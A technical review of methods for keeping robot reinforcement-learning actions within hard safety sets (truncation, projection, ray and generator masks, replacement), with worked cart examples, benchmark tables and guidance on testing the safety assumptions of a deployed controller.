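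*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) studies limits on how fast joint commands may change in robots whose joints differ in speed. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, the hip commands may change 2.2 times as fast as the ankle commands. An earlier squashing method confines the changes of all joints to a ball whose radius can't exceed the smallest limit. For the simulated robot Ant, with four limits of 0.2 and four of 0.5, this ball fills only 0.04% of the box of permitted changes.

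Liao and colleagues instead squash each joint separately. The network outputs a number $z$ for each joint, and the new command is

$$a_t=a_{t-1}+R\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+z^2}}.$$

$R$ is the upward distance $u-a_{t-1}$ when $z$ is positive and the downward distance $a_{t-1}-l$ when $z$ is negative. For the cart at 0.8, these distances are 0.2 and 0.5, so $z=1$ gives an action of 0.94 and $z=-1$ gives 0.45. The action's log-probability is the log-probability of $z$, minus $\log R$, plus $\tfrac32\log(1+z^2)$.

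This mapping covers the whole box except its boundary. But if the previous command was 0.99, close to the motor's limit of 1, and $z$ has a mean of zero, half of all new commands fall between 0.99 and 1. If the previous command was exactly 1, $R$ is zero for positive $z$ and the log-probability is infinite.

They compared their mapping with tanh on the same intervals, with clipping, and with the ball. The table gives average returns over five SAC training runs. The clipping column uses the version in which the critic learns from the clipped actions.

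| Robot | Per-joint squashing | Per-joint tanh | Clipping | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3112 | 2719 | 1998 | 1448 |
| Humanoid | 5620 | 4868 | 5204 | 2742 |
| HalfCheetah | 4290 | 4205 | 3796 | 1432 |
| Hopper | 2610 | 2334 | 2319 | 2195 |
| H1, rough ground | 37.1 | 34.6 | 23.1 | 0.8 |
| G1, flat ground | 5473 | 5145 | 5213 | 1312 |

The first four rows are MuJoCo tasks. The last two are more detailed simulations of Unitree humanoids, with rate limits based on the manufacturer's specifications. On rough ground, the H1 fell in 49% of episodes with per-joint squashing, 59% with tanh, 70% with clipping and 100% with the ball. On flat ground, the G1 rarely fell with per-joint squashing, tanh or clipping. A simpler form of clipping, in which the critic did not account for the clipping, had no falls and followed the commanded speed about as closely as per-joint squashing.

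The ball's failure is clear, but the advantage of Liao and colleagues' mapping over tanh is less certain. On HalfCheetah it was 85 points, while the mapping's returns had a standard deviation of 682. Liao and colleagues attribute the advantage to slopes that shrink more slowly than those of tanh as $z$ grows. At $z=3$, the slope relative to $R$ is 0.032 for their mapping and 0.010 for tanh. But when both methods use 99% of the available distance, the slope is 0.003 for their mapping and 0.020 for tanh. They also claim that the ratio between the slopes of different joints never exceeds the ratio of their limits. This is false even for two identical joints, because outputs of 0 and 3 give slopes that differ by a factor of 32.

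Stolz and colleagues' truncated SAC can handle limits that change with the previous command if the program adds that command to the state and recomputes the endpoints at every step. Liao and colleagues say this in their appendix, but their comparison table lists the method as unable to handle such limits. Their own method needs the same two steps. For the cart with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the interval from 0.3 to 1 gives $Z=0.50$. If the cart then executes 0.6, the next interval runs from 0.1 to 1, and with the same mean and standard deviation, $Z$ becomes 0.63.

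*Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, had already combined truncation with moving limits. They truncate a Gaussian to the interval from −1 to 1, keep its mean inside with tanh, and rescale each sample to the limits of the current state. Since the truncation always happens on the same interval, a narrow permitted range doesn't make $Z$ small. With a standard deviation of 0.5 before rescaling, $Z$ stays between 0.50 and 0.95. They leave limits on the rate of change to future work, but their method can handle them by using the interval above.

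They tested moving limits on a simulated three-lane highway, with a deterministic policy and truncated exploration noise. The controllers with limits never crashed during training and converged after about 200,000 steps. Controllers that learned from penalties took about 800,000 steps and still crashed occasionally. This shows the benefit of enforcing the limits, but not whether truncation enforces them better than clipping or squashing. Liao and colleagues didn't test a truncated policy either, so their results don't show whether per-joint squashing would outperform one.

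## Truncation, projection, rescaling or replacement for safe sets

Clipping and squashing handle each motor separately, so they can't enforce a limit that couples several motors, such as the slanted face of the triangle or the drone's narrow strip. For such sets, there are three alternatives to truncation. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a safe one. Rescaling maps the motors' whole range into the safe set, so it changes safe actions as well.

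The cart near the wall shows how differently these methods behave. Its network again outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its safe accelerations run from −1 to −0.5 m/s². For the ray mask and the generator mask, which are both forms of rescaling, the program first clips the network's output to between −1 and 1.

| Method | Output −0.6 becomes | Output 0.3 becomes | Average executed (m/s²) |
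|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation by rejection | −0.6 | a new draw | −0.69 |
| Projection | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.54 |
| Random replacement | −0.6 | a random safe action | −0.74 |
| Replacement by full braking | −0.6 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Ray mask | −0.73 | −0.6 | −0.65 |
| Generator mask | −0.9 | −0.675 | −0.75 |

### Projection and the gradient it loses

Projection executes the safe action $\tilde a$ that minimises $\|\tilde a-a\|^2$, where $a$ is the network's proposal. If the safe set is convex, there is exactly one such action, and for a polytope finding it is a quadratic program. If only one face $g^\top a\le b$ matters, there is a formula:

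$$\tilde a=a-\max\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top a-b}{\|g\|^2}\Big)\,g.$$

The triangle's slanted face has $g=(1,1)$ and $b=0$, so the proposal $(0.8,0.4)$ becomes $(0.2,-0.2)$. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues put this formula on top of a policy network in 2018 and called it a safety layer. They learned $g$ from data, so the layer's safety depends on the learned model's accuracy, and Krasowski and colleagues classify its guarantees as probabilistic rather than hard. The formula also fails at corners. The proposal $(3,-3)$ violates two of the triangle's limits, and correcting one violation leaves the other.

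Projection leaves the density inside the safe set unchanged and puts all the remaining probability on the boundary. In one dimension it is the same as clipping, so the cart usually brakes at exactly 0.5 m/s², which leaves full braking as its only safe action in the next step. If the cart instead took the truncated policy's average action of −0.69, it could next choose anything from −1 to −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the safe set.

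Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term action aliasing for the fact that many proposals lead to the same executed action. On the triangle, $(0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ both become $(0,0)$ and earn the same reward, so the reward carries no information about which of them was closer to being safe. An algorithm that differentiates through the projection has to multiply the critic's gradient by the matrix of the projection's derivatives, which for this face is

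$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps every vector along $(1,1)$ to zero. Suppose the best action is $(-0.3,-0.3)$ and the network outputs $(0.5,0.5)$. The critic's gradient at the projected action $(0,0)$ then points along $(-1,-1)$, so the matrix maps it to zero and the network's output doesn't change, although a better safe action exists. At a corner of the safe set, the whole matrix can be zero.

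A Gaussian policy trained with the score doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the score is not zero for unsafe proposals. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad proved in 2020 that the score of the proposal gives an unbiased gradient for the projected policy, so projection needs no normalising constant. But if nearly all proposals are unsafe, most of them differ only in noise, and most of the information has to come from the few safe ones.

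### Projection in the policy or in the environment

A program can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only the proposed action and the resulting reward, or it can make the projection the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. They also prove that the updates are identical for stochastic policies whose advantages come from a critic that evaluates only states. PPO usually estimates its advantages this way, so the result should apply to PPO if its probability ratio uses the density of the proposed action.

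Whether the projection is in the environment or the policy matters for algorithms that follow the critic's gradient with respect to the action, such as TD3, which trains a deterministic policy. If it is in the environment, the critic estimates the value of the proposed action before projection, and the true value is constant along the direction of projection. A perfect critic would therefore have no gradient in that direction, but a learned critic's errors may still produce one. If the projection is in the policy, it removes that gradient component regardless of the critic's accuracy.

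In the environment version, the common remedy is to subtract a penalty of $w\|a-\tilde a\|^2$ from the reward. The policy version can add the same squared distance to the policy's loss. This added term moves proposals towards the boundary but not into the interior, and it ignores an action's effect on later steps. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic that learns the discounted sum of all future penalties. This critic is differentiated with respect to the proposal, so its gradient doesn't pass through the projection.

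They tested all five versions with TD3 on a pendulum, a 2D drone, a navigation task with three obstacles, and a house with a battery and a heat pump. The table shows average returns over seven training runs, using the best of four values of $w$ for the versions with a penalty or an extra loss.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
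|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | **−7.5** |
| Drone | −49.4 | **−42.8** | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | **−26.1** | −31.0 |
| House | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | **−12.6** |

Without a remedy, placing the projection in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. Both remedies fixed most of this. The distance loss did best on the navigation task, where the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary and the policy does not need to reach the interior. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies because their results use the best of four weights, picked after the fact, while the plain versions had only one setting. Even with this advantage, the reward penalty lowered returns on the pendulum and in the house.

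On the pendulum, raising the penalty weight $w$ from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13 to −45 for the penalised version with the projection in the environment. The same change helped on the drone, where the program projected only 46 proposed actions per episode at $w=2$, compared with 194 without a penalty. Differentiating through the projection made training take 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as leaving it in the environment.

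For stochastic policies, Markgraf and colleagues used A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Plain projection failed on the pendulum, with a return of −177. The return rose to −25 with the best reward penalty and to −7 with a distance loss on the Gaussian's mean. On the drone, the penalty did better than the distance loss (−50 against −59), and on the navigation task plain projection beat both. The appendix gives distance-loss results for the house, but they are identical to the TD3 results, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

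### Replacement by a random or fallback action

Replacement needs only a test for whether an action is safe and a way to produce one safe action. The replacement can be a random draw from the safe set or the output of a fallback controller, such as full braking. Random replacement adds a uniform density of $(1-Z)/V$ to the base density on the safe set, where $V$ is the set's volume. A fallback puts all of the probability $1-Z$ on one action. In both cases, the learning algorithm can treat the replacement as part of the environment and use the score of the proposed action, as with projection.

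Replacement changes where training moves the mean. Suppose the reward favours gentle braking. Under projection, raising the cart's mean from 0 to 0.1 raises the average acceleration from −0.537 to −0.526, so training pushes the mean further from the safe interval. With full braking as the fallback, the same change lowers the average from −0.958 to −0.968, because more proposals are unsafe and each is replaced by full braking. Training therefore moves the mean towards the safe interval, even though the reward doesn't penalise unsafe proposals. Using a random safe action as the fallback has a similar but milder effect if that action is usually worse than what the policy would have chosen.

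This may explain an early benchmark result. Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and a simple form of rescaling on a pendulum and a 2D drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs each. On the drone, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. However, they averaged over algorithms with continuous and discrete actions, and their rescaling worked only for boxes with the same centre as the motors' range, so the result is weak evidence about the newer masks. They also report that small numerical errors sometimes left the projection's optimiser without a solution, so the controller still needed a fallback.

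The same benchmark compared training on the executed action with training on the proposed one. Using the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because the replacement action can be very unlikely under the policy. The effect was most visible with PPO, which assumes its data come from the current policy. For both methods, training on the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each intervention worked best.

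A policy trained with random replacement may also come to rely on randomness to succeed. In the navigation task of Stolz and colleagues, such policies often reached the goal during training, but none of the ten displayed runs reached it when the controller used the Gaussian's mean instead of random draws.

### The ray mask

The ray mask moves every action along a straight line towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

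$$\tilde a=c+k\,(a-c),\qquad k=\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda$ are the distances from the centre to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the motors' range, measured in the direction of $a$. For the triangle with centre $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and the proposal $(0.5,0.5)$, the safe set ends at $(0,0)$ and the motors' range at $(1,1)$. This gives $k=\tfrac14$ and an executed action of $(-0.125,-0.125)$. Different proposals always give different actions, so there is no aliasing. The critic's gradient along the ray shrinks to a quarter but does not vanish, and the network can still reach $(-0.3,-0.3)$.

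The method works with any convex set whose centre and boundary are known. For a zonotope, computing each boundary distance requires solving one linear program. The guarantee holds only for proposed actions within the motors' range. In the cart example, distances above the centre are scaled by $k=\tfrac17$, so an unclipped draw of 1.5 would become −0.43, which leads to a crash.

Stolz and colleagues write that the resulting distribution generally has no closed form, but its density is easy to compute once $k$ is known. The factor $k$ is constant along each ray, so in $n$ dimensions the mapping scales volumes by $k^n$, and

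$$\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(\tilde a\mid s)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-n\log k.$$

If the program clips the proposals first, this holds except for the small probability that clipping puts on the edge. The last term doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the score and of PPO's ratio, and PPO works unchanged with the log-probability of the proposal. The term does matter in SAC, because it is large where the safe set is narrow. It is $\log 7=1.95$ for most of the cart's proposals, and a program that omits it gives the cart an entropy bonus for staying near the wall, much like one that omits $\log Z$.

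The price of the ray mask is that it distorts safe proposals. The cart's output of −0.6 was already safe, yet the mask turns it into −0.73. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this with a curved version that replaces the executed distance from the centre, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}\lambda_a/\lambda$, by

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,\frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}{\tanh(\lambda/\lambda_{\text{safe}})},$$

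where $\lambda_a$ is the proposal's distance from the centre. The cart's −0.6 now becomes −0.62. But an output of 0.3 becomes almost exactly −0.5, and a small change in that output moves the executed action by only 0.0009 times as much, compared with 0.14 for the straight version. The curved mask thus inherits much of projection's problem with gradients.

### The generator mask

The generator mask requires a zonotope with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$. The network outputs one number per generator, and the controller executes

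$$\tilde a=c+Gz,\qquad |z_i|\le1\ \text{for every }i.$$

Applying the mask takes only a matrix multiplication. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\tilde a$ is Gaussian too, with mean $c+G\mu$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^\top$. Stolz and colleagues derive the score for the mean as

$$G^\top(G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(\tilde a-c-G\mu).$$

However, a Gaussian $z$ can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so the mask guarantees safety only if the program bounds $z$. The cart's safe interval has centre −0.75 and a single generator of length 0.25. With mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, 2.3% of draws exceed $z=1$ and send the cart into the wall. Clipping $z$ restores safety but makes the Gaussian formula for $\tilde a$ inexact. The program can then use the score of the unclipped $z$. This is unbiased for the same reason as the score of a proposal before projection, but it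 is noisier when there are more generators than motors.

The zonotope requirement can exclude many safe actions. If the safe set is a triangle, for example, a zonotope inside it covers at most two-thirds of its area, because zonotopes are centrally symmetric. Adding generators gives a closer fit to symmetric sets, but it also concentrates the actions near the centre, because an action reaches the boundary only if many components of $z$ are extreme at once. For six motors, evenly spread generators and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each component of $z$, the executed action's standard deviation in any direction is about 17% of the distance from the centre to the boundary with 12 generators and 10% with 36.

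Stolz and colleagues state that for intervals and boxes both masks reduce to the rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues had used. This is true only if the safe box has the same centre and proportions as the motors' range. For the cart, for example, the two masks turn an action of 0.3 into −0.6 and −0.675.

### Learned mappings and counted rejections

FlowPG, which Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar introduced in 2023, learns the mapping. It trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, to turn simple random noise into actions spread over the permitted set. The policy then picks a point in the noise space, and the flow maps it to an action. The flow's weights stay fixed while the policy learns, so the change of density does not affect the score, as with the ray mask.

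A learned mapping suits safe sets whose shape is too complicated for a zonotope, but it is only approximate. A controller with a hard constraint therefore still has to check each action, and project unsafe actions or replace them with a fallback. Some unsafe actions are unavoidable if the safe set has gaps, because a continuous mapping of a connected space has a connected image. For the robot that can pass a pillar on either side, this means some outputs must steer into the pillar.

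Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) keep rejection sampling but change the decision process. Their method, ARAM, treats each rejected draw as a step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty. The penalty trains the policy to propose safe actions, which raises the acceptance rate.

In a policy-gradient method, counting the rejected draws has another benefit, because their scores supply the missing gradient of $\log Z$. The base score averages to zero over all draws, safe and unsafe. There are on average $(1-Z)/Z$ rejected draws per executed action, so the sum of their scores averages

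$$\frac{1-Z}{Z}\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big|\,a\ \text{unsafe}\big]=-\nabla_\theta\log Z.$$

The cart example averages 6.36 rejected draws per action, each with an average score of 0.435 for the mean. Together they contribute 2.77, exactly the correction truncation requires. The program must credit rejected draws with the outcome of the action that follows, without discounting the return between draws. The estimate works for sets of any shape, but it becomes noisy and slow when $Z$ is small.

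### Truncation against the masks

Stolz and colleagues tested truncation against the ray mask, the generator mask and random replacement on four tasks, using PPO and training each combination of method and task ten times. In Seeker, an agent has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In the 2D and 3D quadrotor tasks, the quadrotor has to hold a position. Walker2D is a walking robot with six motors whose commands must satisfy $\|a\|\le1$, which imitates a battery's limit on total power. The table gives the average return after training, with the training time in brackets.

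| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safe set | −71.0 (0.05 h) | −0.80 (1.0 h) | −1.00 (0.5 h) | 1 (0.35 h) |
| Random replacement | −60.2 (0.8 h) | −0.25 (2.8 h) | −0.68 (1.8 h) | 235 (0.9 h) |
| Ray mask | −20.5 (0.9 h) | −0.26 (3.1 h) | **−0.63** (2.0 h) | **1942** (1.0 h) |
| Generator mask | **18.6** (0.7 h) | −0.25 (2.5 h) | −0.68 (1.5 h) | 1444 (0.6 h) |
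| Truncation | −13.7 (1.6 h) | **−0.23** (4.1 h) | −0.66 (3.1 h) | not tested (about 60 h) |

On the quadrotors, the four safe methods performed about equally, with differences no larger than the spread between runs. On Seeker, the generator mask's lead over truncation is more than three standard errors, even if each standard deviation covers only the ten trained policies. On Walker2D, the environment ended an episode whenever the robot exceeded its power limit, and ordinary PPO learned nothing because 92% of the possible commands exceed it. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO reached 2178, so enforcing the limit with the ray mask reduced performance only slightly. The generator mask used 36 generators on Walker2D. It had outperformed the ray mask in early trials with 12, which is consistent with many generators concentrating the actions near the centre.

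This test was unfair to truncation because the truncated policy's update treated $Z$ as a constant, which Stolz and colleagues suspected was why truncation converged somewhat worse. They also tuned every method separately, with 50 trials per task. On Seeker, this tuning gave truncation a learning rate about one-ninth of the generator mask's, which may have limited the harm from the noisy, uncorrected score. This may also partly explain why uncorrected truncation did reasonably well here but failed in most of the later benchmarks, which took their settings from untruncated algorithms.

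The slowdown on Walker2D, about 170-fold compared with ordinary PPO, is not inherent to truncation either. Stolz and colleagues attribute it to the hit-and-run walk, whose step count grows cubically with the number of action dimensions. But that count rises only from 64 for the 3D quadrotor's four motors to 216 for Walker2D's six, while the extra time compared with the generator mask rose from 1.6 to about 59 hours. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from approximating the round power limit with a 36-generator zonotope, because finding where a line crosses the zonotope's boundary requires linear programs. For the round set itself, solving a quadratic equation is enough. Rejection sampling might have avoided the walk entirely, because 91% of draws from a Gaussian centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 fall inside the limit.

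Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff later addressed both weaknesses with their combined sampler and box estimates of $Z$. They trained only on tasks with two or three action components, so their results don't show how corrected truncation would perform on Walker2D.

### Projection against the ray mask

Walter and colleagues compared projection with the ray mask on a pendulum, a 2D drone and a house with a battery and a heat pump, with ten runs per combination. They used PPO, SAC and SHAC. SHAC differentiates the reward through a physics simulation, and therefore through the safety mapping too. The averages leave out runs that never converged.

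| Task | SHAC, projection | SHAC, ray mask | PPO, projection | PPO, ray mask | SAC, projection | SAC, ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −10 | −12 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Drone | −333 | −251 | −402 | −379 | −338 | −377 |
| House | −89,167 | −8,793 | −2,293 | −339,006 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

Neither the ray mask nor projection is better overall. On the house task, the ray mask was about 80 times better than projection with SAC and about 150 times worse with PPO. Walter and colleagues attribute the failure with PPO to optimal actions on the boundary of the safe set. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAC did best with the ray mask on the same task. In their experiments, neither PPO nor SAC accounted for the mapping. This doesn't harm PPO's score, but it means SAC uses the entropy of the proposed actions rather than the executed ones, and on the pendulum its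 critic's error kept growing.

The results with SHAC match the theory more closely. The pendulum has a single motor, so projection removes the entire gradient of an unsafe proposal. Two of ten runs with projection got stuck, compared with none for the ray mask and one for unsafe training, which uses no safe set. Adding the squared distance to the loss made projection perform as well as unsafe training in most cases. For the ray mask, Walter and colleagues tried ignoring the mapping's derivative and passing the critic's gradient straight through. This matched unsafe training on the drone, but one or two runs per task got stuck. The curved ray mask with the distance loss gave the best results on the drone.

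On the pendulum, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as without a safe set, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. The ray mask's extra time comes mainly from computing the centre of the safe set in every state. On Walker2D, where the set never changed, training with the ray mask took only 2.7 times as long as with ordinary PPO.

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues published a larger robotics benchmark of action constraints in 2023. Markgraf and colleagues describe it as concentrating on deterministic policies and static constraints, so it is only indirectly relevant to a Gaussian policy whose safe set changes with the state.

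### Choosing a method

The learning algorithm and the form of the safe set rule out some methods regardless of performance. TD3's policy is deterministic, so it has no density to truncate. If the safe set is known only through a yes-or-no test, the centre needed for the ray mask and the faces needed for projection are not available.

| Situation | Method to try first | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or box, PPO or SAC | Truncation with exact $\log Z$ | Exact formulas; far better than uncorrected truncation, but not tested against the masks |
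| Zonotope with few generators, PPO | Generator mask with bounded $z$ | Best on Seeker, level with the others on the quadrotors, shortest training time of the safe methods |
| Other convex set, many motors | Ray mask | Best on Walker2D; very uneven results in the house |
| Existing barrier-function or predictive filter | Projection in the environment, with a distance penalty if it helps | Strong baseline in the tests of Markgraf and colleagues |
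| TD3 and time to spare | Projection in the policy, with a distance loss or penalty critic | At least level with the penalised environment version on all four tasks |
| Safety test and one known safe action only | Replacement | Best on average in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues; poor on Seeker and Walker2D |

When the safe set is a polytope and there are two or three motors, truncation is a reasonable alternative to the ray mask as long as rejection sampling usually succeeds within a few draws. The choice then depends on whether the best actions lie at the limit of the safe set. Projection often lands exactly on the limit, and the ray mask reaches it whenever the network outputs the end of the motors' range. A truncated policy usually stays short of the limit, which lowers return if the best actions are there but leaves the cart more room in the next step.

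The rankings in the house task changed so much with the learning algorithm that a table of average returns also can't replace a test on the task at hand. Someone choosing a method today would benefit most from a comparison between truncation that includes $\log Z$ and the ray and generator masks, with the same safe sets and separate tuning for each method. The 2024 test left out $\log Z$, and the benchmarks by Krasowski, Markgraf, Walter and their colleagues did not include truncation.

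## Running the controller and checking the safety claim

Truncation stays in place after training, so the safety claim depends on the program that computes the safe action set and on the sensors and motors, rather than on the network.

### One control cycle

The cart changes its acceleration once a second, so the next command must be ready when the current second ends. In each cycle, the program should:

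1. Estimate the state in which the next action will start.
2. Compute the actions that are safe in every state the sensor readings allow.
3. Run the network and choose an action from the truncated policy.
4. Check the exact command that will go to the motor.
5. Prepare a backup, such as full braking, that is safe to start when the new action ends.
6. If any step fails or the deadline passes, execute the backup from the previous cycle.

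The estimate has to be for the moment the new action starts, because measuring and computing take time. Suppose the sensors measure the cart at 0.875 m from the wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s, but the new action starts 0.1 s later and the cart coasts until then. The cart will be 0.775 m from the wall when the action starts, which lowers the highest safe acceleration from −0.5 to −0.606 m/s².

Sensor errors also lower the limit. If the measured distance may be wrong by 5 cm and the speed by 0.05 m/s, the cart could be closer and faster than measured, and the limit is −0.628 even without a delay. Full braking is safe in every state the cart could be in, but other systems may need different actions in different possible states. For those systems, Krasowski and colleagues point to predictive controllers that include the measurement error in their plans.

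The check in step 4 has to come last, because later processing can make a safe action unsafe. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s², the cart's limit is −0.613. If the motor accepts commands in steps of 0.01, rounding to the nearest step gives −0.61, which is outside the set. A smoothing filter can cause a larger error. If it averages a new command of −0.692 with a previous command of 0, the cart brakes at only 0.346 m/s² and crashes.

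The check also has to cover the quantity the limit applies to. *Real-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot arm whose policy adds a bounded correction to a planned path 20 times a second. The largest possible change between two corrections uses 95% of each joint's speed limit. The planned path adds its own speed, so, as the paper notes, the bound doesn't guarantee that the joints stay within their speed limits.

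*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) builds the last two steps into a controller for robot arms. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposes a short sequence of motions. The program checks whether the space the arm would sweep through is free of obstacles, then searches for a stopping manoeuvre that could follow the proposed motions. If both steps succeed, the arm executes the proposal and the program stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise, the arm follows the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle, so it always has a verified way to stop.

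The backup also has to start on time. If the cart brakes at 0.5 m/s², it ends the second with exactly enough room to stop under full braking. If the program then overruns by 0.2 s while the motor holds the old command, the cart will be 3.5 cm from the wall, moving at 0.4 m/s, and will need 8 cm to stop. The motor's own controller should therefore start the backup whenever no valid command arrives.

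### Running a sample, the mean or the mode

After training, the cart could keep sampling its actions from the truncated distribution, or it could always execute that distribution's mean or mode. These choices leave very different margins when the network outputs its usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how far from the wall the cart would stop if it braked fully after this step, and what would happen if the brakes were 5% weaker than the model assumes.

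| Executed action | Acceleration (m/s²) | Spare distance | With 5% weaker brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | −0.5 | 0 | Always crashes |
| Mean | −0.692 | 17 cm | Can stop 14 cm from the wall |
| Sample | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 38 cm | 11% of draws lead to a crash |

The mode lies on the boundary of the safe set, with no margin, because the network's mean lies outside the set. If the set is convex, the mode is the safe action nearest to that mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. When the standard deviations are all equal, the controller therefore executes the same action as one that projects the network's mean onto the set. Training with truncation may have produced a different network, but at run time truncation then does not keep the action off the boundary.

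The mean's margin isn't dependable either. If training narrows the standard deviation to 0.025, the truncated mean moves to −0.5012. It is better to build the margin into the safe set by including the disturbance when calculating the set. The mode is then −0.613, which is safe if the brakes are 5% weaker, and the mean is −0.77.

Controllers that run a fixed action use either the mode or the mean of the policy. Stolz and colleagues propose the mode for evaluating trained agents. With Beta policies, *SOMA* (2026) uses the mode on a four-legged robot that moves objects, while *Solving Multi-Entity Robotic Problems Using Permutation Invariant Neural Networks* (2024) uses the mean. For a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, stretched to a motor range from −1 to 1, the mode is −0.33 and the mean is −0.2. The controller's return has to be measured with the action it will execute, because training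 optimised the return of random draws.

For a polytope, the mean has no simple formula, but the program can estimate it by averaging many draws. The average is safe if the safe set is convex. If the set has a gap, as for the robot that can pass a pillar on either side, the average may steer the robot into the pillar. The mode is always a permitted action, but finding it is NP-hard for general non-convex sets, so no known method is fast in all cases. Stolz and colleagues suggest searching a convex set inside the safe set instead.

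### Testing the assumptions

The proof that the cart never hits the wall holds only under the following conditions.

| Assumption | Sign of failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model covers the real dynamics | The next state lies outside the predicted set | Compare recorded motions with the model's predictions |
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | Prediction errors grow towards the bound or exceed it | Run trials with the heaviest load, worst surface and hottest brakes |
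| The state estimate stays within its error bounds | Estimates jump, or the robot touches something missing from its map | Compare with an independent measurement; add unexpected obstacles |
| Every action starts on time | Missed deadlines, frequent use of the backup | Measure the delay from sensor to motor under full processor load; stall the solver on purpose |
| The safe set is never empty | The solver finds no solution | Solve for states on the edge of the invariant set; check the starting state |
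| The code matches the proof | Possibly none before a collision | Check actions with a second program that uses a different method |

Comparing the model with recordings can reveal errors in the model long before a collision. If the cart starts at 1 m/s and the program commands −0.6 m/s², a model with a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² predicts a speed between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s after one second. A recorded speed of 0.52 m/s shows that the model is wrong, even if the nearest wall is 50 m away. Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and they recommend checking it against recordings. Their survey also describes work by Fulton and Platzer, in which a monitor continues this comparison while the controller runs.

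Recordings can disprove a bound but can't prove it. If 3,000 independent transitions all stay within the predicted sets, the violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The cart makes one decision per second, so a rate well below this could still mean a violation every few days. The result also applies only to the test conditions. A hard guarantee therefore needs a bound with a physical justification, such as the lowest friction the wheels can have on any permitted surface.

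Errors in perception are harder to bound than errors in braking. A sensor's noise may stay within 5 cm, but if it misses an obstacle entirely, the error can be any size. An assumption about sensors can also easily be too strong. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based method requires a backup controller that keeps the system in its invariant set under every possible sensor error, but it models those errors as Gaussian. Gaussian errors can be arbitrarily large, so hardly any feedback controller can meet this requirement exactly.

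Some methods also guarantee their limits only up to an error that depends on the time step. In Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, the developers of ATACOM, a method for learning under constraints, report that constraint violations can't be exactly zero because the controller acts in discrete steps. Shorter steps make the violations smaller. The developers don't consider this a major problem, since real robots have noisy sensors and imperfect motors. The remaining error does mean that the limit needs a margin.

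A check that repeats an error in the code is unlikely to find it. For example, if a polytope has the wrong face directions, a membership test that uses the same inequalities will accept the same unsafe actions. An independent check should simulate the chosen action and the backup after it, and allow for rounding at the boundary, which Krasowski and colleagues identify as a source of unsafe actions.

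Published formulas should be checked too. The *RAIL* paper encloses a joint's motion by drawing a rectangle around an arc of the unit circle. If the joint turns from −60° to 60°, the arc's horizontal coordinate runs from 0.5 to 1. The printed formula gives a rectangle from 0.25 to 0.75, because it centres the rectangle on the chord instead of halfway between the chord and the arc's midpoint. This is probably a misprint, since the proof describes the correct rectangle, but a program that used the printed formula could miss collisions.

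A trained policy is a poor test of the safety claim because it may rarely come near the limits. The guarantee should hold for any choice within the safe set, so the tests should include random actions and a policy that always picks the most dangerous permitted action. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) used a random policy for this kind of test. Its legged robot switches to a recovery policy when it enters a set of risky states. The researchers derived this set from theory about when a robot can regain its balance, then adjusted it on the real robot to prevent falls.

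### Safe sets estimated from random samples

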